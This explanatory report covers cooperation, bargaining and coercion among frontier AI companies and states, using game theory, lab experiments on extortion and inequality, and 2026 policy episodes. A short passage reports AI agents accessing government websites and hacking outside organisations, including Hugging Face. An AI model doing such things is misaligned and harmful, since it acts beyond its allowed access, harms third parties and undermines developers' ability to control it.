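# Cooperation norms among AI developers and states under unequal power

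## Who holds power over whom in AI, and what there is to agree on

Cooperation norms in AI are written or unwritten expectations that companies and governments will hold back from things they could do alone, such as releasing an untested model, on the understanding that others will hold back too. The most important companies here are frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build models at or near the highest level of capability that exists. The United States and China are far ahead of other states, together accounting for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

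All of these parties need others to show restraint. A company that spends an extra three months on testing falls behind any rival that does not, and a government that keeps AI out of some military role wants to know that its adversaries are doing the same. But the parties are unequal, and some could do others great harm. Why would a strong party that could get its way by threat agree to a bargain, or keep one it had made?

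In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of a 1966 book on military power, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished seizing something from making its owner hand it over. Force can seize, block or destroy, but it achieves only what needs no help from the other side. A government can shut down an AI model by force, but the company's researchers have to choose to comply before it can get a candid account of where the model fails or the design of the next one. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal writes that both kinds of knowledge are mainly inside the frontier companies, which makes these companies indispensable partners for states.

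This explains why brute force is of limited use against an AI company, but not why a government would offer anything in return, since it could also threaten people into working. Whether the stronger party offers something depends on what the weaker party can withhold or do in reply, and on how well people work under threat. Whether it then keeps the bargain depends on much the same things, and on whether it expects to want something from the same partner again.

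### What the parties could agree on

The central subject between companies is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability. With a gap that small, a company that slows down alone soon loses its place, so each has a reason to want a joint arrangement and a reason to cheat on it. Companies could also agree on common tests before release, on warning each other about incidents, and on uses that all of them refuse, so that a customer turned away by one company does not simply go to another.

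A government wants early access to new models, prompt reports when something goes wrong, and AI for its own use, including military use. A company wants contracts, permits for data centres, rules it can plan around and freedom to sell abroad. The main things they have to agree on are therefore testing, incident reporting and permitted uses. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the country's capital-markets regulator around mid-year. A few days later, company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a breach,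 and Görgen, a critic, regards the result as self-regulation turned into state policy.

States have the most to agree on with one another: who may buy advanced chips, which military uses to rule out, how fast to let capabilities grow, and whom to call after an accident. Any dialogue between Washington and Beijing also has to deal with verification, which means checking by inspection, monitoring or technical means that a party keeps its promises. The record on military AI is discouraging. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments the more capable they were of deploying such weapons.

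Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Dependent states have a more basic concern, and chiefly want some assurance that they will not suddenly lose access to frontier models.

### Where power comes from

A power asymmetry exists when one party can harm the other, or do without it, more easily than the reverse. A lead in capability creates one by making the leader hard to replace, but only while the lead lasts. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight rivals, which anyone can download and run and many of which are Chinese. An average can hide a wider gap on a task that matters. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi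 K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 software vulnerabilities in July, it never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of twenty, though the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers would face.

A chokepoint is a supply that few control and others need, such as advanced chips or rare earths. Control of one usually takes longer to build and to lose. Market share alone is a poor measure of how strong that control is. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also considers the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to qualify a new supplier, existing stocks and the time needed to build new capacity. A buyer who finds a substitute chip may still have to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

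The holder of one chokepoint often depends on another. American companies lead in chip design but rely heavily on Asian factories for fabrication, memory and packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes how a country with a near-monopoly on refining, further upstream, exercises its power through export licences rather than price. Using a chokepoint also gives the other side a reason to develop alternatives. By early 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu had trained an advanced model, GLM-5, entirely on Huawei chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

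Legal authority belongs to states. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Such authority can also lapse with an election. Chesterman notes that the Biden administration adopted export controls on certain advanced models in January 2025 and that its successor declined to enforce them.

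A state without a frontier developer can still close its market. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, note that the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. They also expect a "Brussels effect" in AI, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is simpler than two. States with large markets have more of this leverage. In Singapore, the technology industry accounted for 17.7% of GDP in 2024, and Singh and Reuel suggest that a company could deter strict oversight in such a country merely by threatening to leave.

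All these advantages are weaker when the other side can walk away, and its ability to do so changes over time. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk in early 2026, in a dispute over military uses of its models, those models were still running across the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). Companies also try to make it easier to leave their suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

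### Strong in one way, dependent in another

Anthropic is at the technical frontier but relies on others for much of what keeps it there. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists Anthropic's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, especially TSMC's, among the main risks in the company's share prospectus. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power, own part of the company and compete with it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), sales through those two companies made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, and they kept about 16 cents of every dollar.

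A government can harm an AI company through the companies that supply it. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the US war secretary appeared to threaten to bar the department's suppliers from any commercial relations with the company. Chatham House, in *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), judged that this would kill any company that depends on Amazon for its cloud storage and Nvidia for its chips. The dispute was still before the courts in October, when Nolan (2026) reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

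The government also needed something from Anthropic, though. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had relaxed the controls two weeks after the June export order, and that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, Tsiporah Fried writes that the company had reportedly agreed to strengthen its safeguards and let the government see future models before their release. If so, the government used its authority first but ended up with a promise of continuing help, which it could not have obtained just by ordering something switched off.

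States with little frontier technology have looked for other sources of influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) proposes that middle powers can gain it by mediating and certifying where great powers cannot verify one another's capabilities or commitments. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies to make a similar case for convening talks. It argues that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has more say over AI rules than its technology would suggest, because it hosts talks in which American, Chinese and Indian initiatives meet on its terms. However, policy documents are weak evidence of what a government would give up to keep its word, and convening talks probably would not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe in June.

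### Four modes of company and state power

Singh and Reuel object to treating companies and states as rivals for a fixed stock of power. They sort the ways companies and states act on each other into four modes and study one case of each mode.

| Mode | Typical means | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A company strengthens a state | Obeying its rules; supplying surveillance or military tools; raising growth | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that censors its models' answers on topics sensitive to Beijing |
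| A company weakens a state | Resisting orders; threatening to relocate; withholding details of its models | Meta, whose platforms foreign groups have used to interfere in elections |
| A state strengthens a company | Subsidies; lighter rules; priority access to chips and electricity | US policy since January 2025, including support for Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure |
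| A state weakens a company | Fines; audits; export controls; cutting off power or cloud services | The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act |

Singh and Reuel admit that the scheme records the direction of an effect but not its size. The scheme also leaves out later effects. A state that relies on a company's surveillance tools grows stronger at first but may later find that it cannot govern without them. A single episode can also involve more than one mode. The June export order weakened Anthropic, and the reported settlement then had Anthropic strengthen the state. The modes in which one side helps the other matter most for bargaining, because parties that can only hurt each other have much less to trade.

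### Cooperation, bargaining and coercion

In *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of the world economy, the political scientist Robert Keohane defined cooperation as parties adjusting what they do to what others want, in response to actual or potential conflict. If each party's policy already suits the others, there is harmony and nobody needs to cooperate. Two AI companies cooperate if each delays a release by a month to run the same safety tests, knowing that the other will do so. Keohane thought a dominant power and weaker partners could cooperate, and did not expect the gains to be equal.

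Bargaining is one way to reach an agreement. Each side controls something the other wants, and they negotiate over who gives what. A government might offer a company quick permits for a data centre in exchange for access to the company's next model before release.

Coercion means getting agreement by threatening to make the other party worse off than it is entitled to be. An official who tells a company that it will lose its export licence unless it drops a lawsuit against the government is coercing it. Schelling used the word more broadly, for any threat of harm that aims to change a decision, so the threat of a fine for breaking the law would count. It does not count under the narrower definition, because nobody is entitled to break the law without penalty. The two sides often disagree about what the threatened party is entitled to, and philosophers have proposed several ways of deciding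 this.

Actual dealings mix all of these. Keohane cites experiments and studies of international crises in which strategies that combined threats and punishments with rewards brought about cooperation more effectively than persuasion and good example alone. In AI policy, these methods can be hard to separate. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a warning by Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, that the government will probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Commitments that companies sign with that possibility in mind are voluntary mostly in name.

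The same commentary criticizes the lack of a clear threshold for when a company has failed to live up to its side. This is unfair to the company and probably weakens the threat. Schelling stressed that a threat must come with an assurance, so that the target knows what the other side wants and believes it will be spared if it complies.

### Two senses of reciprocity

Reciprocity can mean returning like for like. For example, a company publishes its safety tests if a rival does, and stops if the rival stops. Conditional cooperation makes this a standing policy of cooperating only as long as the other side does. The policy can influence both sides only if each can withdraw something the other would miss. If a dependent state stopped sharing incident reports with the United States, it might have little effect on US decisions.

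Under the philosopher John Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, terms of cooperation must be ones that others could reasonably accept as free equals, and not because someone dominates them.

An agreement can pass one test and fail the other. In the reported settlement of June 2026, the government lifted its restrictions and Anthropic offered safeguards and early access in return, a roughly equal exchange. But the government was giving back what it had taken away two weeks earlier, and Anthropic could hardly refuse, so it may not have accepted as an equal. The reverse is also possible. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models. A small country under cyberattack could offer nothing of equal value for such a guarantee, but the producer state could still grant it on terms that it would accept in the smaller country's place.

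## Conditional cooperation between unequal players

Game theorists usually study like-for-like reciprocity through the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, neither knowing the other's choice. A player gets T (temptation) for defecting while the other cooperates, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Repeated versions usually also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that steady cooperation gives each player more than taking turns exploiting each other.

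Suppose Company A and another frontier developer each decide every three months whether to test their next model thoroughly or release it at once. The most common payoffs in the literature are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases at once | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by releasing at once, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B also releases at once. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. They can't avoid this outcome if they play only once, but in repeated play each can base its next choice on what the other has just done.

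In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had every program play every other hundreds of times. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry since revised, Axelrod gave the results to all 63 entrants in a second tournament, and tit-for-tat won that too. He attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives a player who returns to cooperation, and others can easily work out what it is doing.

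Tit-for-tat's standing has fallen since Axelrod's original tournament. In a close copy of the tournament, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book, it came fourteenth of fifty. How well a strategy does depends heavily on which others it meets. A more basic difficulty for unequal parties is that Axelrod's players all had the same payoffs, so retaliation hurt each of them equally. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) points out that reciprocity works only if the players have enough leverage over one another.

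### How patient each player has to be

To see how much leverage is enough, assume the other side responds to a single defection as harshly as it can, by never cooperating again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is the value a player puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A player with δ = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 next round as much as 9 now.

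A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P ever after, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A player can always secure at least P by defecting, so no response is harsher than grim trigger. If the condition fails, no milder form of conditional cooperation will keep that player cooperating in every round. Tit-for-tat is milder and requires more patience, because a player can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to cooperation. The player gains from this unless δ is at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is two-thirds here.

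The formula contains only a player's own payoffs, so each side has its own threshold, and cooperation lasts only if both meet theirs. For example, a leader and a laggard might both have T = 5 and R = 3 but differ in P, their payoff if cooperation fails. A laggard with P = 1 needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. The leader would do almost as well in an open race as under an agreement, so its P might be 2.5, and it would need a discount factor of at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.8. At P = 2.9, the leader's threshold is about 0.95. At P = 3 it reaches 1, and the leader never cooperates because future payoffs are always worth at least slightly less than present ones. Above 3, the leader prefers the race to the agreement, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

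A bargain between these two is most likely to fail on the leader's side. The laggard's patience cannot make up for this, because the laggard can only threaten a return to a race that the leader does not much mind. The leader's power to harm the laggard does not help either. If the leader could push the laggard's P from 1 to 0, say by cutting off its chips, the laggard's threshold would fall to 0.4, but the laggard was already the more willing to cooperate, and the leader's threshold would stay at 0.8.

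Making the race worse for the leader does help. If a supplier that controls a chokepoint could credibly lower the leader's P to 1.5, the leader's threshold would drop to 0.57. The laggard could also transfer half a point to the leader in every round of cooperation. The leader would then get 3.5 and the laggard 2.5, and their thresholds would be 0.6 and about 0.63. In this example an unequal split is easier to sustain than an equal one, though this does not establish whether it is fair.

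### When one side expects to win

The derivation assumed that the game never ends. If it might end, the discount factor must be multiplied by the probability of another round. Suppose the leader values next quarter's payoff at 0.95 times this quarter's and sees a 90% chance that next quarter's choices will still matter. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, a little above the 0.8 it needs.

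In AI the game could end because one party gains a decisive lead, one so large that its rivals can no longer affect it. The leader stops cooperating if it puts the chance of this above about 16% a quarter. At 20%, for example, its effective discount factor falls to 0.76, though it is as patient as before. The laggard could tolerate a chance of about 47%, but if it understands the leader's position, it has no reason to keep cooperating until the leader exploits it.

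This calculation probably makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it is, because it assumes that cheating today has no effect on who gains the lead. The temptation to cheat grows if cheating improves a company's chances of leading. If T rises from 5 to 8 and S falls by the same amount, to −3, for the company left behind, the leader needs 0.91 and the laggard 0.71, before any allowance for the game ending.

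Cooperation may also collapse long before the danger is high. Suppose both sides know that, from a certain date, the chance of another round will be too low to deter the leader from defecting. They then know the leader will defect on that date. This leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the present. This is a form of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want now fails because one will later have reason to break it.

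The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that real players reason this way. Each side would have to compute when the game will end and know that the other had computed it too. Nobody can do that when the end is a decisive lead in AI. Uncertainty about the other player also helps cooperation. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even in a game of fixed length, two rational players can cooperate until near the end if one thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat.

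A decisive lead may also never come. As long as the leading developers stay within a few months of one another, the chance of another round stays high, which favours cooperation. But the leader's choice depends on what it expects, and a company that thinks its models will soon speed up its research may rate its chances of pulling decisively ahead far higher than outsiders would.

Even players who meet their thresholds may not cooperate. Permanent defection by both is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. So are patterns in which the players cooperate only half or a tenth of the time. Patience makes cooperation possible, but something else, such as an announcement or a precedent, has to lead the players to it.

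### Extortion without superior force

Tit-for-tat ties the two players' scores together on equal terms. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can tie them together on unequal terms, whatever the other does. If X is the extortioner and Y the partner, X can enforce

X's score − P = χ × (Y's score − P),

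where the scores are long-run averages per round and χ, the extortion factor, is a number above 1 that X chooses. With χ = 3, X gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point that Y gains.

To do this, X needs to remember only the last round. With the usual payoffs, X can enforce χ = 3, for example, by cooperating with probability 11/13 (about 85%) after both players cooperated, 1/2 after X cooperated and Y defected, 7/26 (about 27%) after X defected and Y cooperated, and 0 after both defected. In the proof, each player's average score is a ratio of determinants, which are numbers computed from a grid of probabilities. One column of the grid depends on X alone, and X can choose it to make the relevant determinant zero, which is why mathematicians call the whole family "zero-determinant" strategies.

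Against such a player, Y does best by cooperating in every round. Y then averages 1.91, compared with 1 if neither ever cooperates, and X averages 3.73. As χ grows, X's best score approaches 4.33, but Y's falls towards 1, where Y has no reason to cooperate.

X's advantage comes from fixing a policy and leaving Y to adapt, not from greater strength, since both players have the same payoffs and moves. Press and Dyson observe that if Y realizes X could adopt a different policy, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Y can refuse to cooperate, which reduces both players' payoffs, in the hope that X will lower its demand, but this achieves nothing if X has stopped watching the game.

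"Extortion" is a technical term here. X never pushes Y's average payoff below what Y would get without any cooperation, so whether X is coercing Y depends on whether Y is entitled to more.

### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested the theory on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs without being told what kind of opponent it was. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Two programs were extortionate, one strongly and one mildly. The other two were generous, bearing more of the loss than the student when cooperation fell short. Against any of the four, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

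The extortionate programs beat the students they faced, as the mathematics guarantees, but they earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents a round and the mild one 20.8, while the two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. The strong extortioner would have averaged about 37 cents against a fully cooperative student. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

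A student who cut cooperation by ten percentage points against the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Slow learning might explain some of this refusal to cooperate, but students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

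Later experiments make the result look more fragile. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. After a learning period, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People are perhaps less inclined to punish unfairness when no one is there to learn from the punishment. If so, a government might meet less resistance to a standing rule that no official can waive than to a demand that an individual official could drop at any time.

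Whether one human player can extort another depends on their positions. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts destroyed cooperation.

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group had more power than the rest. In the main version of the experiment, that player could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners, who cooperated in 37.1% of rounds while their partners cooperated in 59.2%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1. The Pentagon gained a similar ability to replace a partner when it moved work from Anthropic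 to other suppliers.

Extortion does badly once many players have adopted it, because two extortioners who meet never get beyond mutual defection. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) shows that generous strategies replace extortionate ones in an evolving population, except where the population is very small. That exception matters for AI because only a handful of companies and two states operate at the frontier. The model describes players who copy successful strategies, which fits governments only loosely, but it gives little reason to expect that competition among so few will eliminate extortion.

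### Unequal resources

Hauser and colleagues used a public goods game, which allows degrees of cooperation, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where a player either cooperates or does not. Each player receives a fixed endowment every round and decides what share of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the total equally among all players.

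Suppose two players each have a productivity of 1.6. Each token a player contributes becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally, so the contributor loses a net 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both players are better off if both contribute, but each is tempted to hold back.

Full cooperation is possible only if every player would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by keeping its own tokens once. For player i and partner j, with endowments e and productivities r, the condition is

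δ × (r_j × e_j / 2) ≥ (1 − r_i / 2) × e_i.

The left side is player i's return from the partner's contributions, and the right side is what player i saves by contributing nothing. A rich player with a poor partner saves a lot by not contributing and loses little if the partner stops contributing too. Cooperation is therefore impossible when one player holds too large a share of the endowment, however patient the players are. The proof covers a wide class of public goods games.

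The experiment compared five combinations of endowment and productivity. Its 436 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. The last column of the table gives the lowest discount factor at which both players meet the condition.

| Treatment | Player 1 | Player 2 | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
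| Full equality | 50 tokens, ×1.6 | 50 tokens, ×1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 tokens, ×1.6 | 25 tokens, ×1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 tokens, ×1.9 | 50 tokens, ×1.3 | 0.37 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 tokens, ×1.9 | 25 tokens, ×1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 tokens, ×1.9 | 75 tokens, ×1.3 | Impossible |

Inequality in endowments alone triples the patience (discount factor) that cooperation requires. If the richer player is also the more productive one, the requirement falls slightly below that of full equality, because that player loses very little by contributing. If the richer player is the less productive one, it would save 26.25 tokens every round by withholding and lose only 23.75 in each later round, so no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation.

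People behaved much as the theory predicted. Pairs with aligned inequality produced the largest surplus of the five treatments, and both players gave everything they had in 57.6% of rounds, about the same as under full equality (56.7%). Misaligned pairs and pairs with only unequal endowments contributed far less.

The players also differed over what counts as doing one's share. In aligned pairs, most richer players gave the same proportion of their tokens as the poorer player, so a poorer player who gave all 25 could expect the richer one to give all 75. In misaligned pairs, the richer player often matched only the number of tokens. In 12.4% of those rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer one gave 25 out of 75.

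AI developers would face the same disagreement. A leader and a laggard who each pause for three months give up the same amount of time, but they may give up very different amounts of revenue or position. AI resembles the aligned treatment if restraint by the best-equipped companies makes the most difference, as it would if the most dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier. That is the more hopeful arrangement. But the players in this experiment shared the common pot equally and knew each other's productivity exactly. Developers disagree about how much safety a month of testing adds, and Hauser and colleagues warn that the right amount of inequality is hard to find when productivity is uncertain.

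In their simulations, grim trigger could not sustain cooperation once players occasionally defected by accident, but a more forgiving strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", could. In the two-player game where each contributes all or nothing, a player using this strategy cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round, so a pair that slips into mutual defection soon returns to cooperation. Similarly, a company's accidental delay in filing an incident report should not end an agreement for good.

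### Unequal power to punish

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) let players punish each other, which none of these games did, and made some players' punishments stronger than others'. In the study, 120 people in London played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. After each round, a player could spend one unit to fine the other. A weak player's fine took one unit from its target, and a strong player's took four. Everyone played once against a partner of equal strength and once against one of different strength. The researchers also let players sit out a round, so that strong players could not force weak ones to keep cooperating while defecting themselves.

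Both weak and strong players were more careful with partners who could hurt them. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds against strong partners and 70% against other weak players. Strong players also cooperated more with strong partners, in 84% of rounds compared with 78% against weak ones.

The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the round after they defected against a cooperating partner.

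| Player who defected | Partner did not fine | Partner fined |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 43% | 35% |
| Strong player with a weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| Strong player with a strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Fines did not get defectors to cooperate again in any of these cases, and between two strong players they were associated with a collapse in cooperation. The partner's conduct mattered much more. Defectors switched to cooperation 48% of the time if the partner had cooperated and 10% of the time if the partner had also defected. Players retaliated against strong punishers by fining them in more than a fifth of the rounds where they could, but never retaliated against weak ones. Weak players sat out 19% of rounds with strong partners and 12% with weak ones.

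The figures on fines need care because the researchers did not assign fines at random, and players may have fined the most stubborn defectors, who would have gone on defecting anyway. The results are also hard to reconcile with the evidence Keohane collected, in which threats combined with rewards worked better than good example alone. Legitimacy may explain the difference. A fine that costs the target four times what it costs the punisher also improves the punisher's relative position, and Bone and colleagues suggest that targets may see it as a competitive move. They expect punishment to work better when a legitimate authority or a group of players imposes it, and when the target cannot leave.

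That last condition matters for AI companies because a company that depends on one government for its export licences cannot opt out of dealing with it. Fines might therefore change the company's behaviour more than they changed the behaviour of the players in London. The company can still withhold effort and candour where nobody can easily check.

### From the laboratory to companies and states

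Participants in these experiments earned an average of £16.69 in London and an average bonus of $1.70 on Mechanical Turk, so refusing an unfair deal cost them little. A company's directors answer to shareholders and might accept a payoff of 1.91 where a student would rather take 1 and see the extortioner suffer. The experiments are therefore better at comparing conditions than at predicting levels. They give good reason to think that misaligned inequality is worse for cooperation than aligned inequality, but almost no reason to expect a figure such as 57.6% to hold between Washington and Beijing. Christian Hilbe, who worked on several of these studies, made a similar point in Nautilus' *How the Rich Imperil Cooperation*, saying that his group's models aim to capture the logic of a problem such as climate change but do not solve it.

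Most of the games also pay players only for their own scores, while companies and states often care about being ahead. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment that offered a €10 bonus for finishing ahead of one's partner. The bonus made extortion profitable, and partners could no longer stop it by withholding cooperation, because that lowered both scores but left the extortioner ahead. Developers that see AI as a race with one winner are closer to this experiment than to the one in Kiel and Hamburg.

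States also act through chosen representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected representatives to play for them in a game where the groups had to reach a common target together or risk a shared loss. Voters favoured representatives who behaved like extortioners, pressing the other groups to make up the total while their own group gave less. If voters in powerful countries have similar preferences, their governments may be willing to join an AI agreement but insist that others carry most of the burden.

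## Conditional pledges and first moves among AI companies

The 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* named five factors that would make competing AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote it while affiliated with OpenAI. Four of the factors correspond to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, and the fifth, trust, corresponds to the chance that the other side cooperates.

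| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to cooperate | Raises the expected chance of cooperation |
| Shared upside | All gain if all cooperate | Raises R |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little by cooperating alone | Raises S |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by exploiting the others' restraint | Lowers T |
| Shared downside | All suffer if nobody cooperates | Lowers P |

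In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, trusting a rival to cooperate gives a developer no reason to do the same, because defecting always has the higher payoff. But suppose developers decide that racing ahead alone is dangerous even for the winner, so that T, the payoff for releasing at once while the rival tests, falls from 5 to 2. T is then below the 3 that each gets when both test. If p is the chance that the rival tests, testing has an expected payoff of 3p and releasing at once has one of 2p + (1 − p), so testing is better whenever p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each company prefers to test if its rival does but fears being the only one to hold back.

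### The five factors in 2026

The shared downside has become much clearer. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged every frontier company to act as if the most serious case, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI startup Hugging Face, had happened to it. But most victims so far have been outsiders, and P falls only to the extent that the companies expect to be harmed themselves.

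Amodei also sees more benefit in slowing down than before. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI, so extra time then would have been of little use. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. However, the companies would not benefit equally, because if they all slowed down by the same amount, those behind would stay behind. The technology writer Alberto, of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, judged in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up.

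A company that pauses while others continue is highly exposed because the leading American companies are so close in capability. Their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months, Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so even a six-week delay matters. The advantage from continuing while others wait is probably growing too. WPXI also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI was helping. A company that continues therefore gets a better model, which also speeds up its research on the next one.

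Trust between AI developers is hard to build without information about each other's practices. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

### A pledge that waits for others

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no developer paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic's mid-2026 statement differed because it came from a company that would itself have to pause. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

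Anthropic wanted a cautious form of conditional cooperation, in which several well-resourced developers in more than one country would stop under the same conditions and each could confirm that the others had stopped. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who led, and that a slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

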